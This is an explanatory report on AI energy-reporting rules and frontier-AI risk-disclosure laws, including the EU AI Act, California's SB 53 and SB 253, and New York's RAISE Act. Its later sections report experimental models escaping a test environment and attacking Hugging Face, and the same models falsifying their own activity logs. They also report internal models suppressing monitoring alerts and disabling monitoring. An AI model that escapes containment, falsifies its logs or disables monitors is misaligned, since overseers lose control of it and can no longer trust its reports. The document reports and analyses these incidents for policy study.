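The companies argue that a prompt uses very little energy and that the amount is falling fast. Vahdat and Dean (2025), who presented Google's findings, argued that understanding AI's footprint was crucial and that thorough data on inference had been scarce. Google says its median prompt uses less energy than watching television for nine seconds. The companies' argument is convincing when applied to someone who only chats. A person who sends 50 prompts a day at 0.34 Wh each uses about 6 kilowatt-hours a year,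 roughly what an average American home uses in five hours.

The total depends on how many people do this. Keegan, in *Here's how much power and water ChatGPT might be using per month*, was quick to multiply Altman's figure by ChatGPT's traffic. With 2.5 billion prompts a day, the sum for a year is:

0.34 Wh × 2.5 billion × 365 ≈ 310 gigawatt-hours

This is an average draw of about 35 megawatts, which is a lot for one product but less than 1% of Google's electricity use in 2025. The result also assumes that neither the volume nor the mix of tasks has changed since mid-2025, and OpenAI has not published the data needed to check this. If 0.34 Wh is right for chat but 1% of prompts went to agents using 150 Wh each, the mean would rise to 1.84 Wh and the annual total to about 1,680 gigawatt-hours, more than five times as much. The median would barely change, because the other 99% of prompts would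 use the same energy as before.

Google's company-wide figures show the same contrast. Its electricity use rose from 31 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 43 in 2025, according to *Google's exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* (Joshi, 2026), a critic's analysis of the company's annual report. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) puts the increase at 37%, after 27% the year before.

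Chat prompts like the median one can't explain much of that increase. At 0.24 Wh each, an extra 12 terawatt-hours would power about 137 billion more prompts a day, or 17 for every person on Earth. Most of the extra electricity must have gone to other things, such as training, more demanding AI products, cloud customers and services like YouTube. Google doesn't publish the split, so even an accurate per-prompt figure leaves most of the increase unexplained.

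Critics often cite the Jevons paradox, in which making something more efficient leads people to use more of it. Hausfather, for example, notes that AI's electricity use has grown despite large gains in chip efficiency. But those gains may not have caused the growth, since companies were also training larger models and attracting new users. Demand might have grown even faster without them.

It is also unclear whether models are becoming more efficient across the industry. The Sustainable AI Group found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its estimated energy use. This is compatible with Google's 33-fold fall, because Google measured ordinary prompts in one app, while CLEER gave every model the same amount of text to process. Providers may be running models more efficiently but using the energy saved to run larger ones.

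*AI, Climate, and Transparency* recommends reporting the total energy used by the servers that run a model, which avoids the problem of defining a prompt. A metered total would include agents, reasoning and idle machines, and it would not depend on whether the provider chose a mean or a median. But a total could be large because the model is inefficient or because it is popular. A customer would need to know how much work the servers did to tell the difference, and companies treat their usage figures as commercially sensitive too.

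## Energy reporting rules, 2024 to 2026

Companies voluntarily publish few energy figures, so lawmakers in Brussels, Washington and Sacramento have begun to require some. Each rule covers the energy use of a model, a building or a whole company.

| Rule | What it measures | Who reports | Who sees the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | A model's energy | The provider | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
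| EU data centre reporting, since 2024 | A building's energy and water | The data centre's operator | Governments; the public sees combined totals |
| US Form EIA-872 (proposed) | The energy of a site of 1 megawatt or more | The data centre's operator | The federal statistics agency; the public would see combined totals |
| California's SB 253 | A company's emissions | Companies with over $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state | The public |

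### Models: the AI Act

Providers must document a model's "known or estimated" energy use, but businesses that use a model someone else developed do not have to, according to *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm White & Case. The AI Office can demand the documentation without notice, so providers have to keep it up to date.

The figure stays confidential, even from customers. A provider must give separate documents to companies that build on its model, but the Act doesn't list energy among the required contents.

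The Act also leaves open whether providers must report energy used after training. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) describes the duty as covering both training and operations. According to *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), a legal analysis, negotiators weakened the Act's environmental provisions, particularly on the energy used for inference. Excluding energy used after training fits the text better, because Annex XI lists energy among the details of how the provider developed the model. The provider of an open model also can't know how much electricity other people use to run it.

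The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties, comes with a Model Documentation Form. *Energy and resource efficiency*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, refers providers to this form. The form has a field for the energy used in training. Its only field for use after release is for the computation that a sample task takes, which is a poor guide to energy use. The form could therefore leave out most of the electricity that a popular chatbot uses.

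Providers may also measure training energy in different ways. For BLOOM's final run, a figure based on the whole system's measured power draw is 31% higher than one based on the chips' rated power, and either would count as "known or estimated".

Article 53 of the Act lets the Commission fix this by adopting a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, that sets out how to measure and calculate energy use so that the documentation is comparable and verifiable. In 2026 the Commission was still doing preparatory work. It had commissioned a study on energy-efficient AI and held a consultation that closed on 15 May. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the work covers training and inference and could lead to a measurement framework and an energy and emissions label. The Commission also invited answers from companies that supply components and services,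 according to Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU*. Those companies hold much of the data that providers that rent computers lack.

### The complaint about missing figures

The code lets a provider leave out the energy figure if a cloud or hardware supplier hasn't given it critical information, as long as the provider states what is missing. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislative process, objected to this exception within weeks of the code's publication (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). He wanted the Commission to bring the code into line with the Act. The Commission answered that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate.

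In October 2025 Lagodinsky filed a complaint with the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. He argued that the exemption violated the binding text of the Act and made the transparency duty unenforceable, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*. He also suggested that the Commission approve the code through an implementing act, which would give it general validity across the EU.

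The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. She asked the Commission to address the concern about energy reporting and to explain why it believed it had no power to assess individual parts of the code. She also asked how it would decide whether to adopt an implementing act and requested a first meeting by 20 March, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

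The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 8 October. In *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), she urges the Commission to meet the Act's aims on energy data. She cannot order the Commission to change the code, so the timing is up to the Commission.

The text of Annex XI strongly supports Lagodinsky's complaint. It already lets providers that don't know their energy use base the figure on the computing resources they used. A provider that rents chips by the hour can estimate the energy from the hours it paid for, as IBM did for its Granite model. The exemption makes sense only in rarer cases, such as when a manufacturer keeps a chip's power draw secret. Strubell and colleagues faced that problem with Google's chips in 2019 and left the energy figure blank.

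His claim that the duty becomes unenforceable is too strong. A voluntary code can't repeal the Act, and the AI Office can still ask for the chip-hours and make its own estimate. A delegated act could close the gap without changing the code by setting default values for providers to use when a supplier gives them no data. Setting those defaults slightly too high would give providers a reason to get the real figures.

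### Buildings in Europe

A building is the easiest of the three to measure because the electricity company already meters it. Since 2024, EU law has required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy and water use each year to a European database, but the public can see only combined figures.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, has challenged this secrecy under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. Its complaint argues that EU rules keep the energy and water use of individual data centres secret, according to *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026). Many operators apparently don't report at all. *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water* (Hale, 2026) reported that most were still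 withholding their water and electricity figures. A legal duty to report evidently doesn't produce data without enforcement, and because individual entries are secret, outsiders can't easily identify the operators that fail to report.

On 21 September 2026 the European Commission published common rules for rating these buildings (*Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres*, 2026). It had planned to release the label earlier, but a dispute over nuclear power delayed it, Stan reported in June (*EU tells Big Tech*, 2026). Euronews presented the scheme as an attempt to limit consumption (*EU moves to curb data centre energy and water use*, 2026), and Hale wrote that operators might have to report more data (*The EU will force data centers to disclose how much water*, 2026).

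A rating can help a company choose where to rent computers, but it is less useful for working out how much electricity AI uses, because an efficient building can also be very large. A site with an excellent PUE of 1.1 whose computers draw 100 megawatts uses 110 megawatts in all, while a site with a poor PUE of 1.5 whose computers draw 2 megawatts uses 3. PUE also doesn't show whether the computers are training a model, streaming films or sitting idle.

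### Buildings in the United States

The US government has no measured total for the electricity used by the country's data centres. The usual estimate is about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) takes this figure from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The laboratory's latest edition, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), uses input data from three market research firms.

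On 27 November 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, proposed replacing such estimates with an annual survey, Form EIA-872. The survey would cover every data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. The agency expects about 1,400 responses a year. It would publish only combined statistics, under a 2018 law that protects confidential survey data. Comments on the proposal close on 26 January, and the agency plans to start the survey in 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026).

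The definition of a site matters because large AI data centres often occupy several buildings. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese report, a site can be a building or a clearly separate area within one, together with its cooling and backup power. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling also counts as one site. This should stop operators from avoiding the threshold by dividing a large site on paper.

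The EIA's notice doesn't state whether companies would have to answer. In a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren, the EIA had said it planned to develop a mandatory survey after running voluntary pilots. It began three pilots in March 2026, in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies with data centres. The questions covered energy sources, electricity use, servers and cooling. If the national survey is voluntary, operators with the most to hide could ignore it, and the total would be hard to trust.

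The EIA has reason to be cautious. In February 2024 it began a survey of cryptocurrency miners under an emergency authorisation. An industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued because the survey had not gone through a full review and because, it said, some questions targeted proprietary data. Utility Dive reported that the EIA withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy the data it had collected. That left the agency with a preliminary estimate that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of US electricity, a range too wide to be much use to planners. The pilots and the comment period address the complaint about procedure, but the complaint about proprietary data could easily return once the EIA publishes its final list.

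In Congress, a bill from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer would apply only to sites above 50 megawatts. The 176 terawatt-hours that data centres used in 2023 come to an average draw of about 20,000 megawatts. If all of it went to the EIA's 1,400 sites, the average site would draw very roughly 14 megawatts. Consumption and the largest sites have both grown since 2023, so the bill would cover many of the places where companies train their biggest models. It would still miss a lot of ordinary data centres, some of which also run AI. GPT-3's final training run could have taken place at a 1-megawatt site in under two months.

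Electricity companies are another source of data. 商傳媒 describes a bipartisan bill of December 2026 that would have the EIA add computing sites to Form 861, an existing survey of those companies. 商傳媒 also reports that federal regulators have approved a plan for utilities to list customers of 50 megawatts or more in a register of large loads, including on the PJM grid in the eastern United States. A utility can report a customer's demand from its own meters, without relying on the customer to fill in a form, but it can't see what the customer's computers are doing.

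### Companies: California's first reports

California's SB 253 requires large companies, public or private, to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The detailed regulation took effect on 12 October 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026). The first reports, from around 2,500 companies, were due about four weeks later, according to Marketplace's *California attempts to track AI's carbon emissions* (2026).

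The law follows the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which divides emissions into three "scopes":

- **Scope 1** is what a company emits itself, for example from generators and vehicles.
- **Scope 2** is what power stations emit to make the electricity it buys.
- **Scope 3** is everything else in its supply chain, from the manufacture of its chips to the use of its products.

Hours before the deadline, the federal appeals court for the western states let the Scope 1 and 2 reports go ahead but blocked the Scope 3 reports due in 2027. The court also blocked enforcement of SB 261, a separate law on reporting the financial risks of climate change (Mirza, 2026, *What's next for California's climate laws following an appeals court split decision*). California could still appeal to the Supreme Court.

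The ruling matters more for AI than for most industries because many providers rent their computers. The cloud company usually buys the electricity, so the emissions fall under its Scope 2 and the provider's Scope 3. A provider could train a very large model on rented chips and still report Scope 2 emissions for little more than its offices. The cloud company would report the emissions from that training, but only within a total for all its customers.

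OpenAI and Anthropic have both trained models on other companies' computers, so even complete Scope 1 and 2 reports from them would leave out much of the electricity used for their models. A company's total might be low only because it rents computers. California's air regulator had also promised not to penalise companies for incomplete first-year reports if they acted in good faith, so the early figures may have gaps.

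Mary Nichols, a former chair of the regulator, told Marketplace she hoped publication would press companies to clean up. This could work on a company that owns its data centres, since its total will rise as it builds more, but is less likely to work on a provider that can lower its total by moving work to rented machines.

### Why the totals don't reveal a model's energy use

Suppose that Aldermoor, the invented company with the Saltmarsh model, rents computers in two buildings. Training Saltmarsh, with the earlier experiments, took about 14 gigawatt-hours. The table shows two possible versions of the same year, in gigawatt-hours:

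| Use of electricity | If Saltmarsh is popular | If few people use Saltmarsh |
|---|---|---|
| Training Saltmarsh, with experiments | 14 | 14 |
| Running Saltmarsh after release | 36 | 6 |
| Aldermoor's other models | 10 | 40 |
| **Aldermoor's total** | **60** | **60** |
| Other customers in the two buildings | 30 | 30 |
| **Total for the two buildings** | **90** | **90** |

Saltmarsh used 50 gigawatt-hours in one version and 20 in the other, but the company and building totals are the same in both versions. Someone who had those two totals could work out that other customers used 30 gigawatt-hours, but not how much Saltmarsh used.

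The actual rules would reveal even less. The EIA would add the 90 gigawatt-hours to those of about 1,400 other sites before publishing anything. Aldermoor's report in California would leave out the 60 gigawatt-hours, because the cloud company buys the power, and would give emissions instead of electricity. At 390 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour, 60 gigawatt-hours come to 23,400 tonnes, but a reader would need to know the carbon intensity to convert that back to electricity. The reported emissions could also be zero if they were calculated with the market-based method.

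The AI Act's figure is the only one in the table at the top of this section that covers a single model. On the narrow reading, Aldermoor would report 14 gigawatt-hours to the AI Office in either case. On the broad reading, it would report 50 or 20, which would also reveal how heavily customers use the model.

### Trade secrets, cost and the grid

Providers and data centre operators often treat environmental data as confidential, and Marketplace's *California tries to track AI's environmental impact* (2026) reports that many AI companies guard it like a trade secret. This is reasonable for some of the data, because hourly electricity use at a single-tenant site could show a rival when a training run began, how long it lasted and whether it had to restart.

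An annual total reveals less. Suppose a site averages 100 megawatts, each chip draws 1.15 kilowatts including its share of the server, and the PUE is 1.2. Each chip then accounts for 1.38 kilowatts of the site's power, which implies about 72,000 chips. A rival would learn something from that estimate, but companies commonly announce the capacity of their large sites, often to attract investors or win planning permission. The total is also available only after the year ends, when the chips may be doing other work.

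Cost is a weak objection to reporting, at least for the basic figures. The EIA estimates that its survey would take all 1,400 respondents a combined 12,200 hours a year and cost them $1,158,268, or about nine hours and $827 each. A 1-megawatt site running at full power all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $700,000 at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The survey would add roughly 0.1% to that bill, and a much smaller share at a larger site. Barnaby Lynch of Watershed, which sells software for this kind of reporting, told Marketplace that Watershed builds a company's carbon footprint from records such as energy bills and flight data.

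Splitting the total between AI and other work would cost more. Many operators supply the building, power and cooling to tenants who own the servers, so these operators would have to collect information from every tenant. Tenants would probably resist, and some couldn't separate training from inference without changing how they log jobs.

Planners need more than annual totals. An engineer deciding whether a substation can serve a new campus has to know the campus's peak demand, its location, how quickly its load can change and whether it can cut back when the grid is short of power. National statistics help with long-range forecasts but provide little of this information. A confidential register of large loads can give it to the engineer without publishing the operator's secrets.

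Trade secrecy is therefore a poor reason to withhold data from a regulator or grid operator, but a fair reason not to publish hourly data. Whether to publish annual totals for individual sites is harder to decide. Residents who share a grid and a water supply with a data centre have a strong claim to these totals, and researchers could use them to check estimates that now depend on market research firms. For large sites, these benefits probably outweigh what a rival could learn from one number a year. Publishing only a combined total is easier to justify for a small site with a single customer.

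### What a comparable report would contain

*Information is Power* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that Congress require building operators to report electricity use separately for computing equipment, cooling and power delivery, and to separate training from inference. This would improve the statistics on buildings. To compare models, a reader would also need to know how much work was done with the electricity, and most of those figures belong to other parties, not the building's operator.

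| Field | Who holds the number |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and the dates of training | The provider |
| Chip type and chip-hours, for the final run and for the experiments before it | The provider's job logs; the cloud company's bills |
| Measured power of the servers, including host processors and memory | Whoever runs the servers |
| Energy of idle and reserve machines, and the rule for dividing it among users | Whoever runs the servers |
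| The site's PUE during the period | The building's operator |
| Location and peak demand | The building's operator and the utility |
| Carbon intensity of the local grid | The grid operator or a public agency |
| Clean power bought by contract, as a separate line | Whoever signed the contract |
| Emissions from making the chips and servers | The manufacturers |
| Energy used after release each month, with separate figures for chat, reasoning and agents | The provider, plus every other company that hosts the model |
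| Number of requests and tokens in the same months | The provider and the other hosts |
| Method, margin of error and the name of anyone who checked the figures | The provider and the checker |

For Saltmarsh, the first part of such a report would give 4,000 chips, 1,704 hours (71 days), an average of 1.15 kilowatts per chip with its share of the server, and a PUE of 1.2:

4,000 × 1,704 × 1.15 × 1.2 ≈ 9.4 million kilowatt-hours, or 9.4 gigawatt-hours

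Aldermoor knows the number of chips and the hours, the cloud company knows the 1.15 figure, and the building's operator knows the 1.2 figure. A reader could check the result against the building's meter.

The AI Act puts the reporting duty only on the model provider. A provider the size of Google can report most of the required information from its own records, but a startup that rents computing power has to ask its suppliers, who have no duty under Annex XI to answer. The code of practice now accepts missing supplier data as an excuse for not reporting. A rule that required cloud companies to give each customer its metered energy use and the site's PUE and location would remove that excuse. Cloud companies already record each customer's chip-hours for billing.

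## Risk disclosure becomes a legal duty, 2025 to 2026

The first laws on risk disclosure mostly require companies to describe in writing what they do about their risks, which is harder to compare and check than the quantity the energy rules require. The European Commission published the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025, with a chapter on safety and security for models with systemic risk. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three give legal weight to safety frameworks, which companies had previously written and changed as they liked.

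### What companies have to write

| | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Systemic risk, by default from 10²⁵ operations in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Documents | A framework, and a report on each model | A framework, and a report on each released model | As in California |
| Main readers | The AI Office | The public | The public |
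| Measured effect of mitigations | Required | Not expressly required | Not expressly required |
| Residual risk | Required, with reasons for accepting it | Not expressly required | Not expressly required |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, for breaching the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Meta declined to sign the voluntary EU code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework for the whole company and a Model Report for each model. It normally sends the Model Report to the AI Office by the time the model is released.

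The Model Report comes closest to a full account of mitigation. The provider must estimate each systemic risk in it and compare the risk when mitigations are in place with the risk when the model is at its most capable. The provider also describes the mitigations' limitations, explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and states what would invalidate that explanation. None of the ten providers that Stanford scored in 2023 had justified leaving a risk unmitigated. But each provider still chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies can follow the code and accept very different risks.

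The AI Office receives the report with almost no redactions. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The provider can leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code for general-purpose AI (GPAI) also requires a provider to assign four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider's framework must describe this allocation so the AI Office can find out which part of the company is responsible for a risk.

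*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires more publication but less content. It lists ten subjects that a large developer's public framework must cover, including capability thresholds, mitigations and the developer's internal use of its own models. A large developer is one whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The developer must follow its framework. With each new model it releases, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report.

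SB 53 defines "catastrophic" narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and only in certain ways, such as through expert-level help with a weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The definition excludes fraud, bias and most of the harm a chatbot could do to one user.

The law requires a company to describe its approach to subjects that include the "adequacy" and "effectiveness" of mitigations, but not to publish how much a safeguard reduces a risk or how much risk remains. Aldermoor, the invented company from earlier examples, could probably comply by writing that it had assessed Saltmarsh under its framework, found the risk below its threshold and the safeguards adequate, and involved one outside evaluator in two of the tests. California Assembly staff wrote that an earlier draft "does not prescribe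 any particular standards for these plans", and their September 2025 analysis still called the bill "very light-touch".

SB 53 is stricter about redactions. A company can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted version for five years. A reader can therefore tell a redacted result from a test the company never ran, which was often impossible with voluntary system cards.

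New York's RAISE Act copies California's framework requirements, and the transparency report it requires mirrors California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

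New York may still require more detail than California. A new office in its financial regulator will administer the act, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* says the office can adopt rules to implement it. Those rules might specify what a summary of an assessment must contain. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, neither state's law requires an outside audit.

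The penalties differ far more than the documents do. A provider with $10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $300 million under the AI Act, but at most $1 million per violation in California, or 0.01% of its turnover. California therefore relies mainly on bad publicity, or on finding many violations at once, to deter providers.

### A dispute over a company's own wording

The first public dispute over SB 53 came in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards the framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

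In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the new model's system card. It also conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It had concluded from substitute tests and its staff's judgement that the model lacked this ability. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

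OpenAI may well have intended the narrower reading of its rule, but it explained that reading in the same document that announced the release, when it had an obvious interest in it. SB 53 provides a better route by requiring a company that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A court would have to decide whether a clarification like OpenAI's counts as a material change. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

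The dispute also shows how much the law depends on what a company chooses to promise. If OpenAI's framework had said only that it would "consider additional safeguards where appropriate", the Midas Project would have had almost no basis for its complaint.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office called each one a "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about the duties that Article 55 of the AI Act imposes only on them.

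Mätzler's firm represents general-purpose AI providers, so he saw the process from their side and has an interest in selling help with it. He says the Office was very cooperative until August. He takes the requests as a sign that it now expects every provider to have checked whether its models fall under the rules, drafted its documentation and appointed a representative. He thinks the Office also expects providers to have signed the code or met its requirements by other means.

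The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't answer a request for information, or that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, though the request itself isn't an accusation. The AI Office could use such requests to obtain the test results that system cards leave out, but the Act's confidentiality rules would keep the answers from the public. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models. These channels may matter as much as the requests, since they can reveal facts that a provider would not volunteer.

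### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment during cybersecurity tests and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models. According to the complaint, OpenAI gave assurances that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but for several weeks ignored or missed signs that its models had escaped. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. OpenAI disputes the case.

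The complaint rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The title page cites these two older laws but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still count, because the ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state rely on violations of other statutes. But according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, which is the penalty under the Unfair Competition Law, not SB 53.

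The choice probably reflects what each law offers. SB 53 provides only for fines, and its ban on misleading statements covers catastrophic risk and the company's own framework. Under the older laws, the state can ask a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, repay people who lost money and give up profits, and it does not have to show that 50 people might have died. The fines under these laws could be small. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer who relied on a misleading assurance.

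The state's allegation most relevant to disclosure is that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents of losing control of its models during testing, but told investigators there had been more than 80. If the 27 are among the 80, the public knew of no more than a third. But the two counts may use different definitions, and some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. Outsiders cannot tell, because neither SB 53 nor the industry has a common definition of losing control of a model.

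*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If true, confidential disclosure also failed, even though a law enforcement agency had demanded it.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing further incidents. It says it will keep working with the attorney general.

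OpenAI is right that it is not alone, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their models entered other organisations' systems. Its reports are also fuller than SB 53 required. These facts rebut the complaint that OpenAI alone was careless, but they are little help in judging whether its earlier assurances were true. That depends on what the company told the public before July and what its staff knew at the time.

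The public accounts also show why the wording of these reports matters. According to Xinhua, OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, while Hugging Face said five customer datasets had been accessed. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's statement could easily have concluded that nobody's data was involved.

### Models that nobody has released

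The models in the July incident were experimental, so no system card or transparency report was due. A system card describes a model that people can use. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a company "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party, but not if the third party receives the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. The AI Act has a similar limit. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

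Companies have a sound reason to test models without the usual safeguards, because testers learn little about whether a model could carry out a cyberattack if it refuses to attempt one. The most important tests therefore often leave out the mitigations used on a released model, such as refusal training and filters. Safety during these tests depends on keeping the model isolated and noticing when it gets out. A card that reports a 95% block rate for harmful requests does not show how well a company can do either.

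SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

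The other route is incident reporting, which gives a developer 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official from that office, said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Three of the law's four definitions of such an incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, which nobody has alleged here. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour in a test designed to bring out that deception.

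Snow may have answered too quickly. About two weeks after he spoke, the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, reported that the models had falsified parts of their own activity logs. That looks like deception of the developer, and it happened during a test of cybersecurity rather than deception. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it showed a materially greater risk of an incident that could kill 50 people or cost $1 billion. The office's spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" reportable. Because the law depends on this judgement, a company can decide, at least at first, that it has nothing to report.

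Even when an incident is reported, the public would learn little about it. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report that anonymizes and combines information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report could show that incidents are becoming more common, but not which company had them or whose safeguards failed.

### Did companies disclose more?

No good measurement compares risk disclosure before and after it became a legal duty. The latest Transparency Index came out a month before SB 53 took effect. The reports that the EU code requires go to the AI Office, so outsiders can't count them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

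Companies disclosed more incidents in 2026. OpenAI published its reports on the July attack, and Anthropic and Meta publicised incidents of their own. In October OpenAI reported that models running inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. System cards rarely mention failed mitigations of this kind.

The laws probably did little to bring this about. State officials had said that SB 53 did not cover the July attack, and Hugging Face, which had detected the attack itself, could have announced it anyway. Companies were also under pressure from Congress, the press and a coalition of state attorneys general. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the coalition's demands. Even the fullest report on the incident did not measure how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been,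 because the outside investigators had agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine this.

SB 53 has had a clearer effect on the status of frameworks. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own framework risked only criticism. Under SB 53, the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, and OpenAI had to explain publicly how it read its own rule.

### Does liability make companies write less?

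Two lawsuits in November 2026 gave AI companies' lawyers more reason to worry about what the companies publish, because disclosures gave the plaintiffs more to cite. Four days before the state sued, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, xAI's parent, under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings about AI as evidence that they knew the danger. The state did something similar. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure about disabled monitoring and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

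Withholding information also carries legal risk. The state's main complaint about disclosure is that OpenAI gave false reassurance and left out incidents. If OpenAI had published all 80 incidents and described its safeguards honestly, it would have been much harder to accuse of deception, although the nuisance claim would remain.

Securities law shows that liability can make companies disclose more. Investors can sue a company that leaves a material risk out of the documents it files to sell shares. In its November filing, Anthropic warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be more than the entire insurance industry could cover, a warning it would be unlikely to put on a product page. Anthropic included the warning because leaving it out was riskier, even though lawyers worry that such statements will be used against the company. Two days later, the advocacy groups quoted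 it in their complaint.

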